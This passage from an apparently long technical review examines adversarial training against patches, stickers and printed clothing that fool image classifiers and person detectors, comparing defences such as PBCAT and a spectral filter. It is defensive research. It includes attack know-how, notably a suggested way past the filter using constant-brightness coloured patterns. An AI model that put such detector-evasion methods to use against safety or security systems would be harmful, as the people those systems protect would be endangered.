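| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one attack strength carries over poorly to others, but their results support this mainly for attacks stronger than those in training. At 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 was less than half as accurate as the one trained at 8/255. At 1/255, the network trained at 8/255 was 80.3% accurate, only 6.5 points below the one trained at 1/255. It was already 9 points less accurate than that network without any attack, so the gap reflects the usual drop in accuracy from training against strong attacks rather than a loss of robustness. This fits the distinction between foreseen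 and unforeseen adversaries.

### A bound based on feature variation

Dai and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when robustness transfers. They split a classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final step g, which turns those numbers into scores for the labels. The variation of h under a threat model N is

V(h, N) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

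For each image, this finds the two allowed versions whose features lie furthest apart, measures the distance between them, and averages this distance over images. If the target set T contains the source set S, the theorem gives

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The left side is the threat-model gap, the extra loss caused by the new attack. On the right, σ is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two lists of features, and ρ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the scores. The bound means that a small change in the features can cause only a small rise in the loss.

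In most of their experiments, Dai and colleagues treat the whole network as h, so g changes nothing and σ is 1. For cross-entropy, ρ is about 1.4. Suppose noise can move a network's scores for "cat" and "dog" from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.7 and 1.4, a distance of 0.5, while a patch can move them to −1.0 and 5.0, a distance of 5. If these were the largest distances for a typical image, the bound on the extra loss would be 0.7 for noise and 7.1 for patches. A model with a loss of 7 gives the right label a probability of about 0.001, so the bound for patches would guarantee nothing useful.

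A developer who doesn't know the target attack can't measure V(h, T), only the variation V(h, S) on the training attack. The two are linked if there is an expansion function s, which must satisfy

s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T) for every feature extractor h that the model could learn

The function must also increase with its input, never fall below its input, and approach 0 as its input approaches 0. When such a function exists, reducing how far the training attack can move the features also lowers the limit on how far the target attack can move them.

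Dai and colleagues prove that such a bound exists between norm-bounded attacks if h is linear and doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. A similar calculation works for patches. Two versions of an image within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can differ by up to 16/255 in each value, while two patched versions can differ by up to 1, about 16 times as much. Because h is linear, making a change to the image 16 times as large makes the change in the features 16 times as large too. Patch variation is therefore at most about 16 times the noise variation, which is a very weak guarantee.

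The condition can fail for neural networks, which aren't linear. Suppose every pixel in the images is either black (0) or white (1), and the network first rounds values below 0.3 down to 0 and values above 0.7 up to 1. An ℓ∞ attack with a limit just under 0.3 doesn't change the features, so the source variation is zero, but a sticker that turns black pixels white does change them. An expansion function would have to map zero to both zero and something larger, so none exists.

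Dai and colleagues tested the theory by adding a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty is a constant λ times the variation on the training attack. The next table shows accuracy without and with it. In the warping column, the attacker can use either the training attack or a slight warp. In the last column, the attacker can also use recolouring and stronger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations.

| Images and training attack | No attack | Training attack | Warping added | All attacks |
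|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 4.4% → 18.6% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ℓ∞ | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 34.3% → 42.4% | 25.7% → 31.8% |

The penalty barely changed robustness to the training attack, but it improved robustness to attacks the networks had not seen. The theory predicts this if an expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues also measured variation in 315 saved CIFAR-10 networks for each training norm. In every comparison between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation.

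This is good evidence that steadier features help against other slight changes, but weak evidence about stickers, because none of these tests included a patch. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and that they don't know whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general.

### Features that the training attack leaves alone

Another explanation is that training teaches a model to rely on features the training attack doesn't disturb, and a different attack may disturb exactly those features. This might also explain the face network's trouble with small patches. It would explain why ImageNet-UA scores fell as ℓ∞ training became stronger, which resemblance between attacks doesn't. Stronger training would leave the model with fewer features to rely on, so a new attack would need to disturb fewer of them.

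The most direct evidence comes from handwritten digits. Tramèr and Boneh inspected a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, much like the rounding network above. Most pixels in these images are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker could hardly influence the rest of the network. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels past the threshold, and the network's accuracy against ℓ2 attacks was only 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network.

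Photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, so a threshold is much less useful, and a network trained on them must become robust in some other way. The artificial task proves that relying on different features can cause conflicts, and the digit network is one real case. No one has tested whether such conflicts explain the failures against stickers.

### Limited capacity

A network has a fixed number of parameters, so it may not have room to learn robustness to many attacks at once, but the evidence for this is mixed. The CIFAR-10 networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on two attacks had enough capacity to reach 100% accuracy on their training images, but they did worse on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks may have memorised images because they couldn't find features robust to both attacks.

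Hou and Liu's results also count against the explanation that the network was simply too small. They repeated their experiment with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. When they trained it at 1/255 and tested it at 8/255, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.1%, compared with 20.5% for the smaller network. The larger network also did worse in the same test on two other image datasets.

They then built a single network that takes the assumed attack strength as an extra input and adjusts its features to match. With only 4.6% more parameters, it reached 93.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.2% under attack at 8/255. One network can therefore produce both kinds of behaviour if it is given the attack strength, although a defender wouldn't know that strength in a real attack. The method was less successful for the larger design on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, where accuracy at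 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that limit.

Hou and Liu, however, cite earlier work in which larger networks were more robust at every strength, though the gains levelled off as the networks grew. A proper test would be to train networks of many sizes on one kind of attack and measure their robustness to another, which neither set of experiments does.

### What "similar" means

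The similarity argument depends on how one measures similarity. Pixel distance is the easiest measure to compute, but it often doesn't match what people see. For example, shifting an image by one pixel can change many pixel values greatly while the picture still looks the same.

Human perception is a more natural standard, and researchers approximate it with LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network computes for two images rather than their pixels. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows the attacker any change that stays under an LPIPS limit. Its results are the main objection to the similarity argument, because it produces robustness to several kinds of attack without training on any of them specifically.

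Dai and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained with this method at an LPIPS limit of 1 kept 64.5% accuracy against slight warping and 67.5% against recolouring. It kept 27.8% when the attacker could choose the most effective of warping, recolouring, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 and an ℓ2 attack. Their ℓ∞-trained network, which had a different design, kept only 4.4% even when the attacker could choose only between warping and the ℓ∞ attack. The broader protection lowered the perceptually trained network's accuracy on clean images to 71.6%.

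These results weaken the idea that a developer must train on each kind of attack separately. But they don't show robustness to attacks outside the training set, because that set already covers much of the test. Consistent with this, accuracy against warping was only 5.8% when the LPIPS limit was 0.5 instead of 1, probably because the training set then contained much less of the warping.

Perceptual training also casts doubt on the idea that training on an attack protects against it. The network trained at a limit of 1 kept 9.8% accuracy against the strongest perceptual attack at a limit of 0.5, even though its training allowed changes up to twice that limit. A broader set of allowed changes makes it harder for the search during training to find the worst ones. Adding Dai and colleagues' variation penalty raised accuracy to 30.8%. None of these tests included stickers. A bold sticker is meant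 to be visible, so it probably exceeds any LPIPS limit that developers could use in training.

A developer could also call two attacks similar if they disturb the same features in the model under test. This definition fits Dai and colleagues' theory and the evidence from the digit network. But these features change as the model trains, so two attacks could be similar for one model and different for another.

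Researchers have to choose a measure of similarity before they test whether robustness transfers. Training on pasted rectangles helps against eyeglass frames, and training on patches mixed with faint noise helps against printed clothing. It is easy to say afterwards that these attacks were similar, or that two attacks were different when robustness fails to transfer. If transfer is the only test of similarity, the claim that robustness transfers between similar attacks is true by definition and can't be used to predict when robustness will transfer.

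Sehwag and colleagues avoided this circular reasoning by sorting their transformations into five groups, such as geometric changes and blurring, based on how software produces them. A network trained on one transformation remained vulnerable to many others, especially those from different groups, although some robustness carried over between groups. These results support the idea that a network's robustness to a transformation increases gradually with how closely it resembles the one used in training.

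A better test would rank many attacks before training by their distance from the training attack, using a fixed measure such as LPIPS, then match their strengths and check whether robustness falls as distance grows. Distance probably wouldn't explain the whole pattern, because the distance between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks is the same in both directions, but in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment robustness transferred much better in one direction than in the other.

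## Training on simulated physical attacks

If norm-bounded training leaves a model vulnerable to stickers, developers can train it on stickers as well. They can't know what an attacker will print, so the training stickers will differ from the attacker's in shape, size, position or pattern. Several groups have trained models on one kind of simulated patch and tested them on another, which gives some idea of how much these differences matter.

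### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues noticed that adversarial glasses and stop-sign stickers both cover a small part of the image. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion must keep that part small, but can give it almost any shape and position. The researchers therefore trained networks against an abstract attack, the rectangular occlusion attack, in which the attacker places one rectangle of a fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any colours. The attack is untargeted, so the developer doesn't have to guess which wrong label an attacker will want.

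The strongest version would run PGD inside the rectangle at every possible position and keep the worst result, but this takes too long for training. Wu and colleagues separate the choice of position from the choice of colours:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, a few pixels at a time, and compute the model's loss at each position.
2. Fix the rectangle where the loss was highest.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside it, usually for 30 or 50 steps, with a limit of 127.5 on the 0–255 scale. Starting from mid-grey, this limit allows any colour.
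4. Train the model to give the altered image its correct label.

A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once, adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the 10 or 30 places with the highest totals. Both versions are approximations, because a coloured pattern may do the most harm in a different place from the grey rectangle.

For traffic signs, they trained 16 versions of the network on rectangles that covered about 5% of the image, varying the rectangles, search method and number of PGD steps. After 1,000 attack steps, the best version classified 90.5% of the stickered stop signs correctly, compared with 25% for the undefended network and 62.5% for randomized smoothing. The worst version scored 71%, still better than smoothing. On clean signs of all kinds, the best version was 92.5% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the undefended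 network.

The simulated stickers on the stop signs are small rectangles, so this test stays fairly close to the training examples. Eyeglass frames are a harder test because they form a thin, curved outline. Rectangle training still produced face networks that were much more robust against them than norm-bounded training or smoothing. Training with rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels worked about as well as training with squares of 70 by 70, provided PGD ran for enough steps. Wu and colleagues also tested a group of triangles with a circle, a single large triangle, and a heart that covered 8% of the face, and the protection carried over to all three.

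These shapes look different from a rectangle but may cover the same parts of the face. In Wu and colleagues' example images, the search put the rectangle over the eyes or the upper lip. A network that has learned to recognise people with their eyes covered is well prepared for adversarial glasses of any shape.

Size matters more than shape. The next table gives accuracy under the universal patches from the earlier tests.

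| Images and training rectangle | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 100×50 (10% of the image) | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Faces, 70×70 (10% of the image) | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |
| Signs, 7×7 (5% of the image) | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 72.3% | 58.7% |

The face networks were trained on images with rectangles covering 10% of the area. Patches covering 15% barely reduced their accuracy, but the networks misclassified most faces when patches covered 25%. Some of these errors would occur whatever the patch's pattern, because a patch that size can hide most of a face.

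Rectangle training made traffic-sign networks more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks but made little difference for face networks. At a limit of 4, the rectangle-trained face networks scored between 0.4% and 3.4%, and the undefended one scored 1.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that rectangle training is largely unhelpful against such attacks, which they expected because faint noise changes every pixel. That conclusion is too pessimistic for traffic signs, where rectangle training raised accuracy from 61.6% to between 77% and 80% at a limit of 4, and from 24.7% to between 39% and 47% at a limit of 8.

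### Position and content

A model can learn very little from training patches even when they match an attacker's patch in size and shape. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the image. They kept the patches outside the central 10 by 10 pixels to avoid hiding the object.

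Their attack adjusts the patch's position and colours together, unlike the grey-rectangle method. After each PGD step on the colours, it tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the move that raises the loss most. If no move raises the loss, the patch stays where it is. A faster version tries only one random direction per step. Half of the images in each training batch carry a patch, and the rest are clean.

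The table gives robust accuracy against a patch fixed near the top-left corner and against one that can move in all four directions.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, moving | Signs, fixed | Signs, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 1.2% |
| Random colours, random position | 5.5% | 0.1% | 93.3% | 20.1% |
| Optimised colours, fixed position | 36.6% | 14.9% | 97.0% | 6.1% |
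| Optimised colours, random position | 49.0% | 36.7% | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| Optimised colours, moving in all directions | 72.1% | 54.9% | 96.7% | 89.4% |

Training on square patches filled with random colours gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, even though the patches had the right size, shape and range of positions. To become robust, a model has to train on patches that exploit its current weaknesses.

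On CIFAR-10, training on moving patches protected better against a patch at the fixed position than training on patches at that position did. The network trained at the fixed position scored 36.6%, about half the score of the network trained on moving patches. On traffic signs, the network trained at the fixed position did worse against moving patches than the one trained only on patches of random colours. Rao and colleagues suggest that a patch's position may therefore matter more than its content for these signs.

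Whether it is better to put more computation into a training patch's position or its colours depends on the images. When every network could use the same number of forward passes to build its patches, random positions with more PGD steps did best on CIFAR-10, with 64.3% accuracy against the moving attack, compared with 43.5% for moving patches with fewer steps. On traffic signs, the version that tries moving the patch in one random direction did best.

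These scores depend strongly on the number of attack steps, and a short attack can make the training look much more effective than it is. The CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly placed patches kept 83.6% accuracy against a 10-step attack and 42.8% against a 1,000-step attack.

Unlike norm-bounded training, patch training didn't lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on moving patches misclassified 8.8% of clean images, compared with 9.7% for the ordinarily trained network. Rao and colleagues think patched images are so far from clean ones that learning them doesn't interfere with classifying clean ones. But the patches never covered the centre of the image, and they say accuracy fell significantly without that restriction, for instance when training on random colours.

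Training used only patches computed separately for each image, yet it also protected against universal patches. With one patch for all images and a fixed target label, robust accuracy was 25.2% for the ordinary network and 90.9% for the one trained on moving patches. The universal attack is weaker because a single pattern must work on every image, so a model trained against image-specific patches has already been trained against a stronger attack.

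### From squares to other shapes

A defence that withstands a few differently shaped patches may have succeeded only because the attacks were weak. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by proving, image by image, that no patch of a given shape can change the model's prediction.

Their method assigns each pixel under the patch the range from 0 to 1 and keeps every other pixel at its known value. It passes these ranges through the network one layer at a time to find the lowest and highest score each label could get. If the score for "stop" is at least 1.6 whatever the patch looks like, and every other label's score stays below 1.6, no pattern in that position can make the network choose a different label. The method repeats the calculation for every position, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass at all of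 them.

During training, the developer computes the loss from these worst-case scores. Like adversarial training, this method trains the model to withstand worst-case attacks, but it does so without building any. Chiang and colleagues trained networks on square patches, then certified them against patches of other shapes with about the same number of pixels.

| Images, pixels covered | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
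|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |
| Handwritten digits, 16 | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| Handwritten digits, 25 | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |

The paper calls the transfer surprisingly good, which is true for diamonds and parallelograms. A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it, but most of these shapes don't fit. The scores for rectangles are the worst of several proportions, some of which had slightly more pixels than the square. Lines on handwritten digits are the clear exception, with a loss of 23 to 27 percentage points. A long line can cut through a whole digit, which a compact square can't do, but a truck in a photograph is usually still recognizable behind a thin stripe.

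This certainty comes with low accuracy. With 25-pixel squares, the best CIFAR-10 network had 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy, and Chiang and colleagues doubt that the method in its current form would scale to ImageNet. The transfer between shapes is still stronger evidence than a failed attack would be, because a better attack can't reduce certified accuracy.

### How PBCAT builds a training image

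All of these experiments used classifiers, small patches and attacks confined to one part of the picture. Adversarial clothing covers most of a person, and a photograph given to an object detector may contain many people, each with a patch of their own. Li and colleagues designed PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training) for this harder case. It combines strong changes in small areas with faint noise over the whole image:

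1. Give each labelled object in the training image a patch with a probability of one half, so that the detector also sees untouched objects.
2. Place the patch at random, usually near the centre of the object's box. The patch is a square whose side is √2/5, or about 0.28, of the box's diagonal.
3. Divide the patch into a grid of 8 by 8, which gives 64 sub-patches.
4. Compute the average size of the loss gradient in each sub-patch. Keep the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages and discard the rest.
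5. Shift the pixel values in those 32 sub-patches in the direction that raises the loss, by 8/255 per step and at most 64/255 in total.
6. Add noise to the whole image that changes no value by more than 4/255.

Step 2 places the patch at random because, if it always sat in the same part of the box, the detector could learn to find objects by looking for patches.

In symbols, the complete change to an image x is

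δ = Apply( δₚ ⊙ M, x ) + δ_g

δₚ is the patch pattern and M is the mask, a grid with 1 for each pixel in a kept sub-patch and 0 elsewhere. The sign ⊙ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel, which deletes the pattern in the discarded sub-patches. "Apply" pastes what remains onto the image at the chosen place, and δ_g is the faint noise.

If a person's box is 60 pixels wide and 80 high, its diagonal is 100 pixels and the patch has a side of about 28. The patch covers about 800 of the box's 4,800 pixels. After step 4, the strong changes affect 400 pixels, or 8% of the box.

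PBCAT uses the "free" method of adversarial training, which updates the detector, the patch and the noise from one backward pass, and does this eight times on each batch. Eight steps of 8/255 are just enough to bring a patch value from zero to its cap. PBCAT also uses the gradient to choose the sub-patches, so it doesn't have to try different positions for every object. As in AdvOD, the detector starts from a norm-trained backbone.

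PBCAT's training examples are quite unlike the attacks in the tests. In its patches, a pixel value of 100 can only change to a value between 36 and 164, while AdvPatch can use any colours. The two clothing attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, cover an entire outfit with a continuous pattern, but PBCAT's strong changes cover scattered squares on less than a tenth of the box.

### What PBCAT achieved

The table gives the AP50 of PBCAT-trained detectors under adaptive attacks. The small-patch column is for general photographs with a patch on every object, and the other three columns are for detecting people.

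| Detector | Small patches | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

The Faster R-CNN results against all three person-hiding attacks are the best among the 14 detectors that Li and colleagues compared. Clean performance barely fell, with a score of 95.4 on the clean photographs used for AdvPatch, compared with 96.2 without any defence. The other two detectors had weaker training, with a cap of 32/255 and smaller patches. FCOS scored only 4 points more against AdvPatch than its undefended version, and DN-DETR still performed poorly against AdvTexture.

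PBCAT's gains over norm-bounded training were smallest against the small patches, even though these look most like its training examples. The gains there were 7.1 points for Faster R-CNN and about 1 point for the other two detectors, compared with 8 to 57 points against the clothing. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the small-patch test involves finding 80 kinds of object in general photographs, which is harder even without an attack. But it is hard to see how similarity to the training examples alone would produce this order.

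### Which parts of PBCAT matter

Li and colleagues tested the parts of PBCAT by leaving some of them out, a procedure called ablation. All scores are for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches and faint noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
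| Half with the largest gradients and faint noise | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

The last row has two figures for AdvTexture because the paper reports 60.2 in its main comparison and 63.3 in its ablation for the same setting. The difference doesn't affect any of the conclusions here, but it shows that small gaps between these scores mean little.

The detector trained only on patches was no better against patches than the undefended one, so training on examples similar to the attack is not always sufficient. Adding noise too faint to see to the training more than doubled the detector's score against a visible patch.

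The result also conflicts with the success of patch training on faces, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, so something about this training must have made it weak. One possible cause is the cap of 64/255, since Wu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues let their training patches take any colour. Another is the shorter search. Both groups ran at least 25 PGD steps on each patch in their main experiments, whereas the free method takes one step per update and changes the detector between steps. Li and colleagues didn't test patch-only training with a higher cap or a longer search, so their ablation shows only that patches can fail as training examples.

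AdvOD, which started from a norm-trained backbone and then trained on faint noise alone, scored 56.1, 30.5 and 39.6 on the same attacks. If the patch-only detector also started from such a backbone, as PBCAT's recipe prescribes, training on patches alone may have erased the backbone's robustness. In that case, one effect of the faint noise in PBCAT is to preserve that robustness.

AdvOD was trained without patches, yet it did better against both kinds of clothing than the detector trained on square patches and noise. This suggests that similar examples aren't strictly necessary either. Adding square patches improved results against AdvPatch by about 17 points and seems to have worsened them against AdvCaT by 20. The two detectors come from different training runs, which may have differed in more than the patches, so this comparison is less reliable than those within the ablation.

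PBCAT's large advantage against clothing appears only in the last row, where training selects the sub-patches with the largest gradients. The detector that used a random half of the sub-patches trained on similar-looking images, with the same number of scattered squares and the same noise, but it scored 14.2 against AdvTexture, compared with about 60 when the sub-patches were selected by gradient. As with the random colours on CIFAR-10, an example's value for training depended on how well it exploited the model's current weaknesses, which can't be judged from its appearance.

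Scattering the squares had a separate effect. Using even a random half of the sub-patches raised the score against AdvCaT from 19.5 to 47.0, though it lowered the other two scores. Li and colleagues don't explain this, but a broken-up pattern may resemble camouflage more than a solid square does.

These scores depend on the settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of half lowered the AdvTexture score to 19.0, and treating every pixel as its own sub-patch lowered it to 20.4. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same three attacks used for the final results. The clothing was absent from the training images but had some influence on the design, so an attack not used to choose the settings might do more damage.

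Together, these results are consistent with the premise that a model must train on changes similar to the real attack, as long as "similar" means that they hurt the model in roughly the same way. Scattered squares at the most sensitive points of a person, with faint noise everywhere else, apparently hurt the model in roughly the way printed clothing does, even though they look nothing like it.

### Why larger patches made training worse

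If clothing covers most of a person, an obvious improvement would be to train on patches that also cover most of the person. Li and colleagues tried this with a grid of 16 sub-patches instead of 64.

| Side of the patch, as a share of the box's diagonal | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.42 | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.57 | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

On a square box, the three patch sizes cover 16%, 36% and 64% of the area before the training discards half of the sub-patches. Doubling the side from the smallest size to the largest made the area covered in the training examples more like AdvTexture's, but halved the score against AdvTexture. The score against AdvCaT hardly changed. Li and colleagues say large patches make training "collapse", which fits the AdvTexture result better than the AdvCaT result.

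They guess that either the detector lacks the capacity to learn from such difficult images, or a large patch destroys so much of the object that nothing useful is left to learn. The second guess is convincing for patches that can take any colour, since these can cover a person completely, but less so for these runs if they kept the usual cap of 64/255, because a change that small leaves the outlines of most objects visible.

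Strong ℓ∞ training had a similar effect on ImageNet-UA, where harder training examples made networks worse against attacks they hadn't trained on. The harm was broader with PBCAT, where training with the largest patches also lowered the score against AdvPatch.

PBCAT trains the detector on images with faint noise throughout, which leaves the objects recognisable, and strong changes only in small areas. Although the detector is never trained on strong changes over a large area, such as those in adversarial clothing, it handles them better than detectors trained on larger patches.

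### A norm-trained detector with a filter

In April 2026, Zhang, Chang and colleagues, a group that includes four of PBCAT's inventors, published a defence that does not train on patches. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* describes a filter, called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), that sits in front of the norm-trained AdvOD detector.

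The filter looks for areas with unusually strong contrast. It turns the image grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block has values a and b and the bottom row has c and d, it computes three differences:

horizontal = ½ (b + d − a − c)

vertical = ½ (c + d − a − b)

diagonal = ½ (a + d − b − c)

The square root of the sum of their squares measures the contrast in the block. A checkerboard of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.6, while one of 0.53 and 0.47 gives 0.06. The filter averages each result with those of neighbouring blocks and marks any place where the average exceeds 0.17. It then repeats the process on a coarser version of the image, made from the block sums, to find patterns with larger features. This is a wavelet transform, a standard way to split an image into details of different sizes.

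The filter blurs every marked area and passes the image to the detector. Large and small objects need different numbers of repetitions, so the system runs the detector on four versions of the image, one of them unfiltered, and merges the results. This raises the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

The filter blurs a bold pattern, and a pattern faint enough to pass the filter resembles the noise that AdvOD has learned to resist. Zhang and colleagues tested the design against three adaptive versions of AdvPatch. One optimises the patch through the filter and detector together, one also penalises contrast that would trigger the filter, and one confines all the patch's values to a narrow band around mid-grey.

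| AP50 under AdvPatch | Optimised through the filter | Contrast penalised | Narrow band of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with an ordinary detector | 71.7 | 71.9 | 58.8 |
| Filter with AdvOD | 90.0 | 88.0 | 92.7 |

Using the narrow band was the most effective way to get past the filter when an ordinary detector followed it, and the least effective when AdvOD did. We would expect this if norm-bounded training defends against the faint patterns that the filter misses.

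The next table gives the lowest score that any of the adaptive attacks achieved. AdvTshirt simulates a large patch printed on a moving T-shirt.

| Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with an ordinary detector | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Filter with AdvOD | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

AdvOD without the filter scored only 9.6 against AdvTshirt. Neither part was strong alone against the clothing, but together they scored 70.1 and 54.6. The gain was smallest against AdvCaT, whose restricted camouflage colours also limit its contrast.

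Zhang and colleagues don't include PBCAT in their comparison, but the two papers' results can be roughly compared because their scores for the undefended detector and for AdvOD differ by less than 1.5 points on the shared attacks. The filter with AdvOD did about 10 points better than PBCAT against AdvPatch and AdvTexture and 2 points worse against AdvCaT. On FCOS it did better against all three. So a detector that never trained on a patch can match or beat one that did, provided a filter removes the boldest patterns first. The people who designed the filter still used knowledge of physical attacks.

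There is reason to be cautious about these scores, because filters have a poor record against attackers who take them into account. Chiang and colleagues tested Local Gradients Smoothing, an earlier filter that also suppresses sharp changes in pixel values. With small patches in the corners of ImageNet photographs, the defended classifier was 78% accurate against an attacker who ignored the filter and 14% against one who optimised through it. Zhang and colleagues did run adaptive attacks, but they designed both the attacks and the defence.

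Their mathematical argument also has a gap. They prove that a change within a small ℓ∞ limit can produce only a small contrast at each scale, but this doesn't imply their conclusion that any low-contrast change must be small in ℓ∞. Painting a large area one flat colour can change its pixels greatly while adding contrast only at the edges. A pattern of equally bright red and green disappears when the filter turns the image grey. The attack that penalises contrast could in principle have found such patterns, and it lowered the score only to 88.0, but Zhang and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight. Someone trying to break the defence could start with coloured patterns of constant brightness, which the filter removes and which can be too strong for norm-bounded training to cover.

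## Do results in simulation hold for real objects?

The scores for PBCAT and the spectral filter came from attacks that software inserted into images. Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both defend this kind of test by arguing that printing and filming weaken an attack, so a model that resists the simulation will resist the real object at least as well. Wu and colleagues treat this as evident and don't test it. Li and colleagues point out that attacks typically succeed more often in digital images than in front of a camera, because of printing errors and differences in conditions such as lighting.

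### What the argument assumes

The argument has two premises. One is coverage: the simulated attacker can produce every picture that a real object could produce. The other is search: the test finds the strongest attack that the simulation allows. Together they give

accuracy against real objects ≥ accuracy against the strongest simulated attack = accuracy measured in the test

Accuracy measured in simulation is a lower bound on accuracy against real objects if the simulation covers the real attacks and the search finds the worst case in the simulation. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy in a simulated test, but a better search would have reduced this to 35%. Coverage then guarantees only 35% against real objects, so a real attack could reduce accuracy to 45%, below the 60% minimum implied by the test.

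Errors of this size do occur. For example, running the attack for more steps roughly halved the measured accuracy of one of Rao and colleagues' patch-trained networks.

The drop in success that Li and colleagues mention is for the same pattern before and after printing. It shows that printing makes patterns designed on a computer less effective, but not that the best printed pattern is weaker than the best simulated one, because a real attacker can photograph the print, see where it fails and revise the pattern.

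### Glare, folds, light and the camera

Coverage depends on how the simulation works. Some attacks, such as Rao and colleagues' image-specific patches, let software set every pixel of a sticker to any value, separately for each photograph. Any glare, shadow or crease inside the sticker's outline then produces pixel values that the simulated attacker could have chosen.

A sticker can still change pixels outside its outline. If it is raised, it casts a shadow beside itself, and if it is bright, it can make a camera with automatic exposure darken the rest of the picture. JPEG compression works on small blocks of pixels, so a strong edge can also alter nearby pixels. These effects are usually slight compared with the sticker itself, so it is a reasonable approximation for this kind of attack to assume that the sticker changes only the pixels it covers.

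The argument is less secure for adversarial clothing. The attacker chooses one pattern for all views, and the software calculates how it looks in each. If the software renders only matte cloth, the simulated attacker can't use a glossy print, which could reflect a lamp towards the camera and produce images that no pattern in the simulation would. Accidental glare probably hurts the attacker more often than it helps, but the argument has to hold for an attacker who plans for it.

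Attack designers already simulate some of these effects. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) list lighting, viewing distance, reflective materials and changes in pose among the difficulties. They also describe earlier T-shirt attacks that bend the pattern smoothly in software to keep it working when the fabric wrinkles.

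The choice of simulation can change how well a defence appears to work. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the spectral filter, tested norm-trained detectors without the filter against AdvPatch, which imitates a flat cardboard patch, and AdvTshirt, which imitates a patch on a deforming shirt. Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 55.5 against the cardboard and 9.6 against the shirt, and FCOS scored 30.5 and 7.2. A third detector, YOLOv8, did slightly better against the shirt (43.5) than against the cardboard (38.3). The shirt patch is also larger, so the folds may not be responsible for the differences, but testing Faster R-CNN only with flat patches would still have greatly overstated its robustness.

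### Road signs with realistic patches

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, measured how much a more careful simulation changes the results. They collected 14,651 road signs from 8,433 street photographs from around the world and worked out how a patch would look on each one.

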